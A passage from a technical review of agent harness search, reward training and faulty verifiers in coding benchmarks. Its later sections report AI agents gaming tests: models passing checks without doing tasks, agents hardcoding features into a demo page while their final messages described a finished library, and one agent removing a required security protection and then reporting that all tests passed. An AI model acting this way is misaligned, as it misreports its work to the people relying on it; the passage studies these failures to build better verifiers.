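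GEPA also had more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its written feedback named the relevant articles that the agent had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. The comparison is fairer than this difference suggests, because GRPO has no way to use written feedback and a developer who has it has good reason to use it. But someone has to write the program that produces the feedback, and for many jobs nobody knows in advance which documents the agent should find.

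The maths results fit this account. On AIME, GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA gained 4.7. Feedback on a wrong answer to one competition problem contains little that would help with the next, and a better prompt gives only limited help to a model that reasons poorly.

Even with these reservations, the practical case for GEPA is good. A full set of runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are not public, cost $86 for all six benchmarks and raised the average by 12.2 points. Prompts that GEPA wrote using Qwen3-8B also improved GPT-4.1 mini by 9.0 points without any changes, whereas a weight update for one model is useless to another. For a developer who has 150 examples and can run a few thousand attempts, rewriting the prompt first seems clearly right. The six systems are short, fixed programs that call the model a few times at most, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that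 run for hundreds of steps.

### Searching over the harness code

The prompt is only one part of a harness, and *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the rest can matter. It compared five leading open-source coding agents on 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. All five agents used GPT-4o, so they differed only in their harnesses. The best agent fixed 147 bugs, and the others fixed between 102 and 119. Together, the agents fixed 184 different bugs, but only 52 of these were fixed by all five.

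Hao and colleagues conclude that the best harness failed to solve 37 bugs that the same model could have fixed. Some of this is luck, since a single agent run five times would also solve somewhat different bugs each time. The count includes no repeated runs of a single harness. But the gap between 147 and 102 is too large for luck to explain.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a better harness. Each candidate is a Python program that controls what the model sees, what the agent remembers and how the steps fit together. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, writes the candidates. The system runs each one on a set of practice tasks and saves its code, its scores and the full record of every attempt in a folder. The coding agent then searches this folder with ordinary command-line tools, infers why earlier candidates failed and writes new ones.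 A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds, and the coding agent never sees results from the final test set.

The search works much better when the coding agent can read the full records of earlier attempts. Lee and colleagues tested this on text classification. When the agent saw only the earlier code and scores, its median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy, and adding summaries of the attempts raised this to 34.9%. With the full records, the median was 50.0%, higher than the best candidate from either of the other searches. This supports the argument behind GEPA that a score alone discards most of the useful information, and it suggests that even a written summary discards too much. Testing one harness can produce 10 million tokens of records, so the search only became practical when coding agents got good at navigating large folders, which Lee and colleagues date to early 2026.

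On the final text classification test, the best harness found by the search averaged 48.6% accuracy across three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness, and used less than a quarter as much added text. Most of the gain came from one dataset, predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The new harness was slightly worse than the hand-designed one at predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. In a separate experiment, a harness that looks up relevant material during maths problems improved the scores of five models not used in the search by an average of 4.7 points.

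Hao and colleagues built a similar system, which starts from a minimal harness and learns from about 20 practice tasks. Coding agents often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the grader with an empty patch. The system fixed this with a simple check before submission, which raised the success rate by more than two points. On AppWorld, GPT-5 mini scored 53.0% with the system's harness, up from 48.8% with a standard human-written one. On the harder tasks, its score rose from 34.1% to 40.3%. These gains are much smaller than the 30 to 50 points that training added in LOOP and in the work of Pu and colleagues, but the models were different and GPT-5 mini started from a higher score.

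The system also relies on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rewrite the harness. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own harness, the result was worse than human-written harnesses in most of the fields tested. The method therefore partly transfers knowledge from a large model to a smaller one through text and code.

### Harness search and training on one scale

An agent's expected reward depends on both the weights and the harness, so the training objective can include the two together:

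$$J(\theta,h)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta,h}}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the harness, and the other symbols are as before. Training changes $\theta$ and keeps $h$ fixed, while Meta-Harness does the reverse. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods and then alternated between them, training the model briefly, searching for a harness that suits the new weights, and training again. The models had 2 billion weights for question answering and maths, and 4 billion for chess puzzles. The harness search could change the prompts, the format of tool results and the stopping rules, but not the verifier.

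In question answering with a search tool, harness search matched the best result from training while using only 5.8% as many attempts. Kim and colleagues traced this to retrieval. At first, the agent found a document containing the answer in 27% of attempts. Changing how many documents the harness returned per search and how it cleaned up the model's queries raised this to 61%, while training raised it only modestly. But training did much more to improve how the model used what it found. Given a document with the answer, the trained model answered correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the best harness.

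In maths, harness search achieved almost nothing. On 60 competition problems with eight attempts at each, the model with the best harness answered correctly in two of 480 attempts (0.4%), compared with 15.4% after training. In 96% of its responses, the untrained model hit the length limit before giving an answer. The search tried response caps, turn limits and a step that asked for a final answer, but none of them fixed this. Training cut the share of overlong responses to 31%, because the model learned from its few successful attempts, all of which had finished in time.

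After the model was briefly trained, the same harness search began to work. In one pass of 4,608 attempts, it raised the share of responses containing a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. With the original weights, ten times as many attempts had raised it by only 0.6 points. A harness search can therefore fail even when the harness could be improved, because the model may be too weak to benefit from a better one.

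Alternating gave the best result in all three fields, beating the better of the two single methods by 7.7 to 10.1 points and reaching 24.8% in maths. It also beat a version that could change only the prompts, by 4.2 to 13.0 points, so changing the rest of the harness code brings gains that better prompts alone cannot.

The phases had to be short. When Kim and colleagues trained the model fully before searching for a harness, they got 43.0% in question answering instead of 48.3%, and 15.6% in maths instead of 24.8%. They think long training fits the model closely to a harness that the search then replaces. But phases could also be too short. In one maths run with only two rounds of search per phase, the search accepted a harness that had scored well by chance, the model adapted to it, and the run became unstable.

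The comparison somewhat favors harness search. The attempt counts leave out the work of the separate frontier model that wrote the candidates, and reading those long records takes a lot of compute. Harness search was also compared with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which gained less than full reinforcement learning in the LOOP experiment. For every method, Kim and colleagues report the best test-set score of any checkpoint, which makes all the figures a little too high.

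### Training the harness writer as well

WHALE trains the model that does the task but not the one that writes the harness. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, trained both with reinforcement learning. One model, the Engineer, writes a harness program. The other, the Solver, attempts the task with it, and the outcome is the reward for both. Each had about 9 billion weights. (*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) goes further and trains a single 8-billion-weight model to do both jobs, with results comparable to Meta-Harness on text classification.)

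The main test was ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, such as cleaning a sponge and putting it on a cart. Training both models gave a success rate of 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training only the Solver and 80.5% for training only the Engineer. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 200 test tasks, so training both models led to about 15 more completed tasks than training only the Solver.

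The harness probably contributed little to the 80.5%. The models had already been trained by imitation on agent tasks, and another run in the same study started at 83.0%. Wu and colleagues also report that a Qwen model of the same size without this training solved 40.6% of the chores with its default harness, and between 35% and 45% when frontier models such as GPT-5.5 edited the harness. On these chores, the weights were the main limit, and a better harness became valuable after training had improved them.

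Wu and colleagues also tested WHALE on ALFWorld, where it scored 80.5%, well below the score from reinforcement learning on the Solver alone. Alternating therefore does not always beat a good method of training the weights.

### Why one alternating run collapsed

Before developing their final method, Wu and colleagues alternated between training the Solver and training the Engineer in long phases. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first round, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5% in later rounds.

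To find out why, they saved the harness from the second round and tested the Solvers from the second and third rounds with and without it.

| Solver | Without the saved harness | With it | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Third round | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

With the harness unchanged, success fell by 47.5 points from one Solver to the next. Without the harness, it fell by 34.5 points, so most of the decline came from damage to the Solver itself. The other 13 points came from the harness interfering more with the later Solver than with the earlier one.

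The sponge task shows how this interference works. The harness tracked the agent's progress and gave advice based on it, but a programming error made it look for the last action under the wrong name. It therefore still advised the agent to find and clean the sponge after the agent had done so. The earlier Solver finished the task in 14 turns despite this error. The later Solver also finished in 14 turns without the harness, but with it the agent looped until it reached the 50-turn limit. Perhaps the later Solver had learned to follow the harness's advice more closely, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

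They suspect a vicious circle in which bad advice leads to bad attempts, the Solver learns from those attempts, and the next harness has to work with a weaker Solver. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that both kinds of decline occurred, not that the harness damaged the Solver. Long phases of reinforcement learning can also collapse for other reasons, as Wang and colleagues found in puzzle worlds with no learned harness.

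Training both models at the same time was not enough to solve the problem. The simplest version reached 88.5%, slightly less than training the Solver alone. Wu and colleagues then added four adjustments:

- The networks that predict each model's expected reward receive information about the current conditions, such as the training version.
- Each of these networks has its own scale for rewards, because the Engineer writes once and the Solver acts many times.
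- An attempt counts for less if the other model has since become unlikely to behave as it did then.
- Every third round trains only the Solver, which gives it time to adjust to the Engineer's latest style.

Any one of these alone brought the success rate to about 92%, and all four together brought it to 97.0%. WHALE avoided a collapse more simply, by keeping phases short and testing every new harness before adopting it.

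### Adding modules to a model that is already trained

Many developers take a model that someone else has trained and attach a memory system or a planning routine to it. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained two copies of a model with 4 billion weights on DeliveryBench, a simulation of courier work scored by hourly profit. One copy learned with GRPO and a basic harness. The other learned with SUPO, in which the model summarises its own history every eight actions and works from the summary. The researchers then ran both copies and the untrained model in several harnesses.

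| Harness in the test | Untrained | GRPO | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Debate among several model calls | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
| Reasoning before each action (ReAct) | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct and a running list of tips | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| ReAct and MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct and OpenClaw's memory | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

Two of the three memory systems helped the untrained model by about three points, but all three made the GRPO model worse than it was with ReAct alone. This is probably because the GRPO model had learned to act on text in a certain format, and the memory systems filled its context with unfamiliar kinds of text. The model trained on summaries did better with every memory system. Debate, which leaves the basic memory in place, helped both trained models. The differences are small and come from one trained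 copy per method, so the ranking of the memory systems is unreliable, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent.

This agrees with the NVIDIA experiment that Lambert cites, where most of the gain from training depended on which harness the model had already learned to use. Developers should therefore train a model in the harness it will use. If they improve the harness later, they may have to train the model again to get the full benefit.

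*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao et al., 2026) alternates between repairing the harness, meaning the prompt and surrounding code, and training the model on competition maths with a Python tool. A language model reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause, such as an unclear prompt, a badly defined tool or a mistake by the model itself. It then proposes small repairs to the harness, and the system keeps only those that fix the targeted failures without causing new ones. The model then trains on successful attempts made with the repaired harness. Two rounds raised the average score for models of 8 and 32 billion weights from 58.5% to 78.9%.

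The first pass of harness repairs, before any training, improved on a human-written harness by only 4.3 points, so most of the gain came after training began. The study did not train the model with the original harness, so it cannot show how much the later repairs added.

### Deciding which one to improve

Harness work helps most when the model has the skill for a job but the prompt or surrounding code keeps it from succeeding. For example, the search tool may return too few documents, or the agent may submit an empty patch. Training helps most when the model cannot do the task even with clear instructions. Kim and colleagues suggest a short harness search as an inexpensive check before any long training run. Their maths result suggests repeating the check after some training.

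Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, mostly with 2 to 9 billion weights. Frontier models rarely run out of space before giving an answer, and their developers have already trained them to use tools, so the faults that training fixed in these experiments are less common in frontier models. Most people who use frontier models would therefore probably gain more from changing the harness than from training the model. However, none of these studies trained a frontier model on a narrow job and compared the result with a well-optimised harness, so the question is still open at that scale.

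Improving the prompt or harness still requires a reliable score, because GEPA and Meta-Harness keep the highest-scoring candidates, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 60 equally good harnesses each tried the same 256 problems once, the top one would probably score several points higher than the rest. When Kim and colleagues ran a long harness search on the fully trained maths model, the score on the practice problems kept rising while the test score improved by only 0.2 points.

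More test problems can reduce that kind of error, but they cannot correct a verifier that measures the wrong thing. If a test suite accepts a fake repair, a search over prompts will favour instructions that lead to fake repairs, just as training would favour weights that do. A developer is more likely to notice the problem in a prompt, which anyone can read, than in a model's billions of weights.

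## From what a person wants to a score a computer can give

A person wants something, which is the intent, and writes part of it down as an instruction. Someone turns the instruction into a verifier, which gives each attempt a numerical score, the reward. Training uses only this score, so it cannot recover any part of the intent that the instruction or the verifier left out.

One task from SWE-bench Verified shows how this happens. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, labels for the kind of value a variable holds, and gave a short example of the output they wanted. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*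 (2026) points out that the user's report never mentions the name. An agent can therefore produce the right diagrams and still fail with an import error because its helper has a different name.

Each link lost or distorted something. The user's report left out how the maintainers wanted the code organised. The tests required a name that didn't matter to the user. The pass-or-fail reward gave a working repair the same zero as an empty submission. If another attempt in the group passed, GRPO would make the working repair less likely.

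Faults like this are common because nobody wrote these tasks to grade agents. Developers write a bug report to start a discussion and write tests to check one change. Collections such as SWE-bench pair the two afterwards and include a task if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the official fix. This check shows only that at least one attempt can earn the reward. The tests may still reject a correct solution (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

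### Four kinds of fault

Sometimes the instruction doesn't fully specify the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, gives real examples from GitHub. One instruction is only the words "do-while loop", but the tests also require an unrelated operator. Another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel.

A test can also check something other than what was requested. In a task from PlasmaPy, a physics library, the reported bug is that the library fails to load when an optional package is missing, but the tests run unrelated plasma calculations. In another task, the expected output contains the original developer's typo, so a program that spells the word correctly fails.

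Other tests check too little. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for the data library pandas that passes every test but ignores one of the function's options.

Finally, a check can ignore side effects. If an agent does everything the user requested but also sends a payment request twice, a verifier that checks only for the requested change will still give it full marks.

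Vague instructions mostly cause false negatives, because the agent has to guess what the tests require. Tests that check too little or miss side effects cause false positives, and tests that check the wrong thing can cause both kinds of error.

### How often the tests are wrong

Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks made for training. Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every condition that a fix has to meet. If either model flagged a condition as possibly rejecting correct fixes, coding agents wrote patches that followed the bug report but differed from the official fix on that point. The flag counted only if the tests rejected such a patch.

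By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. In about half of these tasks, the tests required behaviour that was not requested in the bug report. Unstated function names, exact wording and arbitrary design choices were each involved in about a fifth of them. Two researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with those verdicts on 33, so 55% is probably somewhat too high.

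False positives were common too. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests for tasks that survived the audit, 26% were wrong. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. They could not determine whether another 37% were correct. This method misses fixes that are incomplete but break nothing, so the true share of wrong patches could be higher.

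OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 for similar reasons. Its engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Tests enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the problems and checked for extra features in 18.8%. The audited problems were the ones most likely to have faults. The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

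The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. This helps them more when tests are faulty, because a test that requires an unstated detail rewards an agent for remembering the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

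OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Human engineers found 34.1% of tasks broken, compared with 27.4% for an automated review. The two differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the automated review in 4.1%.

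### Changes that nobody requested

A correct attempt makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. In the theory of program specification, the first requirement is the postcondition and the second is the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether the two benchmarks check both.

One AppWorld task is to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two requests for the same debt, and the tests still passed. The tests check which database tables changed and match each new request to an expected debt by its recipient, but they don't count the requests, so the duplicate matches the same debt as the original.

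Abrich repeated the final action in 48 tasks. In six of them, the repeat made an unwanted change that AppWorld's tests accepted, though the tests caught all 168 attempts in which Abrich left work out or entered a wrong value. Adding one check on the number of new records per type of task caught all six unwanted changes and still passed the correct runs.

WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, had a different loophole. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the flag. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it therefore passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field. Running it after every field caught many of these changes, but not an extra text field filled in last.

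Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts don't show how often agents make such mistakes. But 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results did send the same payment request twice. Three published training methods used the task set that includes the dinner example. Their rewards give the duplicate the same score as a correct run, so training would neither encourage nor correct the mistake.

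### Work that no test checks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass the tests without doing the task, on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. They confirmed that this was possible on 331 tasks (18%), with rates between 13% and 24% across the benchmarks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) later revised the count to 323 in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*.

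In one of these tasks, the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the test runs a standard command that lists them. An agent can pass by replacing that command with a script that prints the three resolutions. The most common trick, used in 2,243 of 3,632 successful cheats, was to write a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. These figures show how many tasks an agent could cheat on, not how many it would cheat on without being told to.

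Agents can also neglect unchecked work without being told to cheat. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave two commercial coding agents a working data table written for the web framework React and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. A library's behaviour is visible only when an application uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page. In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see which failed, but could not read the test code.

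Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. With them, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. The agent in the remaining run never used the tests and passed 161. But in seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the agents had written at least some of the main functions, such as sorting and selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding library code was missing or unused. When the researchers disabled the unused code, the scores stayed the same.

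The agents' final messages often described a finished library. In one case, the whole product was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. The instructions had explicitly asked for reusable parts and not a monolithic demo, but the verifier did not check for this. The tests were accurate in the sense that a correct library would have passed all 222.

None of this involved training, and 18 runs of one task are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. But if seeing test results can shift an agent's effort in this way, thousands of training updates based on the same results would probably shift it further.

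### Three criteria for a verifier

The Qwen Team judges verifiers by three criteria. Scalability means that the verifier is cheap enough to score the huge number of attempts that training requires. Faithfulness means that the score reflects what the person wanted. Robustness means that the score remains faithful for unusual or adversarial attempts, and as training makes the agent better at raising it. *The Verification Horizon* argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of the three:

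| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | yes | no, they cover little of the intent | relatively |
| Model judges | yes | yes | no |
| Expert review | no | yes | yes |

The audits support the low mark for the faithfulness of unit tests, but "relatively robust" looks generous. The models in Terminal Wrench got around almost a fifth of the test suites without seeing the test code, and during training the Qwen Team's own agents learned to look up official fixes.

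Model judges can be unfaithful even before an agent is trained against them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a list of facts. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given exactly the same input twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. This is one judge with one set of instructions, and better rubrics may help, but its errors are too frequent to assume that model judges are faithful.

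Expert review is expensive, as the Qwen Team says, and less reliable than the table suggests. Three engineers independently reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified and, according to Zhang, Bai and colleagues, this process discarded 68.3% of 1,699 tasks. But OpenAI's later audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the 500 that remained.

However, those engineers were reviewing tests, while the Qwen Team's claim is about experts reviewing finished work. Reviewing a test suite is harder, because the reviewer has to imagine all the correct solutions it might reject, rather than judge a single patch. The claim may therefore be right, but it doesn't follow that a few hours of expert attention can make an automatic verifier faithful.

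The three criteria are useful for comparing verifiers, but each is a matter of degree. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. The theorem adds little to the argument, because a verifier only has to judge the attempts it receives, and the usual problem is that nobody specified the right behaviour.

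### Filtering out badly specified tasks

Developers can check tasks before training on them. The Qwen Team built a judge for this purpose, a language-model agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It answers two questions about each task:

1. Is the instruction clear enough for a software engineer to make a meaningful attempt?
2. Do the tests match the instruction, or are they stricter or more lenient?

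The team compared the judge's answers with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right, recall is the share of actual positives that it found, and the F1 score is an average of the two that falls sharply if either is low. The F1 score for clarity was above 90% in every version. The judge was less accurate on whether the tests match the instruction. The best version, which was given worked examples and the official fix, had a precision of 75.9%, a recall of 87.2% and an F1 score of 81.2%.

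If a positive verdict means that the tests match, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approves still have mismatched tests. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 47 positive cases, so the differences between versions amount to a few tasks.

The judge found far more bad tasks among those that a model never solved in repeated attempts. Many of these tasks are badly specified, though a developer might mistake them for the hardest ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with their stricter method. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the tasks that their model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the instruction of one never-solved task raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

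Training on the filtered tasks improved the Qwen Team's model on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Filtering also removes many tasks that the model could never solve, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from more accurate rewards or from fewer wasted attempts.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues separated the two explanations better. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on sets of 512 tasks and ran each experiment three times. The original and audited sets had almost the same average difficulty.

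| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Auditing the tests raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no overall gain. The differences are small and individual runs overlapped, but GRPO's formula gives a good reason to expect this result. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, so a test that rejects everything only wastes computing time. The harmful tests reject some correct fixes and accept others. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the weights, compared with 0.9% from faulty tasks that it never solved.

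In one pandas task, the bug report calls for a deprecation warning but does not give its wording. The hidden test requires the official sentence word for word. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two happened to match the official sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO reinforces the two that passed, so the model learns to guess the official phrasing.

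The extra tests in the last row of the table targeted false positives, which are wrong patches that pass the tests. They caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample but made no detectable difference to scores on the two benchmarks. The benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so their scores could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer of them.

### Fuzzing a verifier with wrong answers

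In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to verifiers. The method generates answers that are known to be right or wrong, runs the verifier on them and counts the verifier's mistakes. It needs no training run, so a developer can do it before training with little compute.

Ray wrote verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs and fixed them one step at a time. A maths checker that accepted the first number anywhere in a response passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. A checker for tool calls that looked only for the required fields passed 87% of the wrong calls, and checking the values in those fields improved it most. A simple search that used the faulty maths checker as its reward reached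 an average score of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were correct.

Ray chose both the bugs and the wrong answers, so these rates don't show how faulty real verifiers are. A test of math-verify, an open-source checker, is more informative. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of these, but it could read only 76% of the responses, while math-verify could read 90%. Making a verifier stricter can therefore create false negatives if the verifier stops recognising valid formats.

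The same idea works for agents, except that a wrong "answer" is a whole attempt. Zhang, Bai and colleagues started from reference solutions and removed or altered parts of them. The tests in the DeepSWE benchmark were written by hand to accept any working solution. On 36 of the benchmark's 106 tasks, the official patch still got full marks after the researchers removed one block of changes. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of 146 tasks, because the correct response to those requests changes nothing in the database and the verifier checked nothing else.

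Fixing such loopholes requires testing with correct attempts too. Zhong and colleagues automate the process with three agents. One looks for a way to cheat, another changes the verifier to block it, and a third solves the task honestly to check that the new verifier still accepts real work. In one experiment, they replaced the honest agent with a single reference solution to save time. The repaired verifier then blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference solution did not use.

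### Proving that a task is broken

Fuzzing tests the verifier with particular attempts, whereas *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove that a task's instruction and tests contradict each other, so no attempt can satisfy both. Such tasks are dangerous as well as useless. Given a corrupted test, one agent removed a security protection that the instruction required it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

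SpecGuard uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. One model reads the instruction and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal version of the intended behaviour. Another model translates the tests, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks the claim

$$\neg\exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f)\wedge\mathrm{Test}(f)$$

which means that no program $f$ satisfies both the specification and the tests. In practice, the specification is itself a program. If it returns 5 for some input and the test demands 6, every program that follows the specification must fail the test.

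Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests in SWE-bench tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of these tasks, wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, and gave no verdict on 34.9%. An ordinary model judge always gave a verdict and missed 39.8% of the conflicts. Counting all correct detections, the judge found slightly more conflicts with this model, about 60% compared with about 57% for SpecGuard. However, SpecGuard rarely approved a broken task, and anyone can check its proofs.

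A valid proof can misrepresent the task, because Lean cannot check whether the formal versions match the original text and tests. In a manual check, 52 of 60 proofs represented their tasks faithfully. SpecGuard reported conflicts in 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge. Some of these tasks may really be faulty, but false alarms at that rate would matter a lot when conflicts are rare. If 100 tasks out of 1,000 were contradictory, SpecGuard would find about 57 of them and raise about 54 false alarms. It detected nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub.

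Many common faults also involve no contradiction. The Pylint tests require a function name that the user never mentioned, but a program can have that name and still draw the right diagrams. SpecGuard should give no verdict in such cases. An agent can expose the problem by writing a different but correct fix and running the tests on it, as in the SWE-Gym audit. Fuzzing with wrong attempts is better for finding tests that check too little. It is also better for finding unwanted side effects, if someone thinks to try them.

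### Intentions that nobody wrote down

Some requirements aren't in the instruction but exist elsewhere. For example, a company's policy may require an agent to ask for confirmation before issuing a refund, even if the customer's request doesn't mention it. Developers can collect such rules and add them to the verifier.

Deriving the instruction and the verifier from the same document is safer still. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this for long programming tasks. In one, an agent upgrades an interpreter for the language Lua through successive versions. The official description of each version defines the task, and Lua's official test suite checks the result. The tests use only the interfaces that the instruction names, so the agent can organise its code however it likes. Experienced engineers also compare each instruction with its verifier before the task enters the benchmark.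 Relying on a shared document works well for languages and protocols, which have detailed standards, but most office work has no such standards.

Neither fuzzing nor SpecGuard can recover an intention that nobody wrote down. Fuzzing depends on someone knowing that an answer is wrong, and SpecGuard relies on the written instruction to define what the person wants. Someone who asks an agent to collect money for a dinner would object if it sent a duplicate request, but would probably not think to forbid it. As the Qwen Team observes, people often cannot state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one.

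## Late and rare rewards, partial credit and reward shaping

A verifier can score every attempt correctly and still provide very little training signal. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no signal from that group, even if a misspelt variable was the only thing wrong with one attempted repair.

Long tasks make this common. An agent that makes the right choice 95% of the time gets through 60 steps without a mistake in just under 5% of attempts, and through 120 steps in about 0.2%. At 0.2%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so their odds are better. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and found that researchers tend to add scores for intermediate steps, because a single final score carries less information as tasks get longer.

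Such scores can speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns to do.

### How a bonus can change the goal

Suppose a developer wants the agent to check its work and adds 0.1 to the reward for every test run. An attempt that repairs the bug and runs the tests three times scores 1.3, while one that runs the tests 20 times and changes nothing scores 2.0. If a GRPO group held only these two attempts, the repair would get an advantage of −1 and the other attempt +1, so training would make repairs less likely.

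*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses favour longer attempts and give an agent a reason to put off finishing. Giving a bonus only once per attempt stops it from accumulating, but can still change which strategy training favours. Suppose a successful repair earns a reward of 1, and writing a test that reproduces the bug earns a one-time bonus of 0.3. An agent that goes straight for the repair and succeeds half the time averages 0.5. An agent that always writes the test first, and then has time to finish only 30% of repairs, averages 0.6, so training favours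 it even though it repairs fewer bugs.

A simple precaution is to give the bonus only when the attempt succeeds. *LexiHorizon* (2026) does this for agents that search for information over many steps, giving a capped bonus for tool calls only if the final answer earns some reward. Twenty pointless test runs in a failed attempt would then earn nothing. The bonus still reinforces longer successful attempts more than shorter ones, up to the cap, which is deliberate because the system is meant to encourage more searching. The bonus doesn't help when every attempt fails.

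### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards at intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. The developer chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising each state $s$ is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

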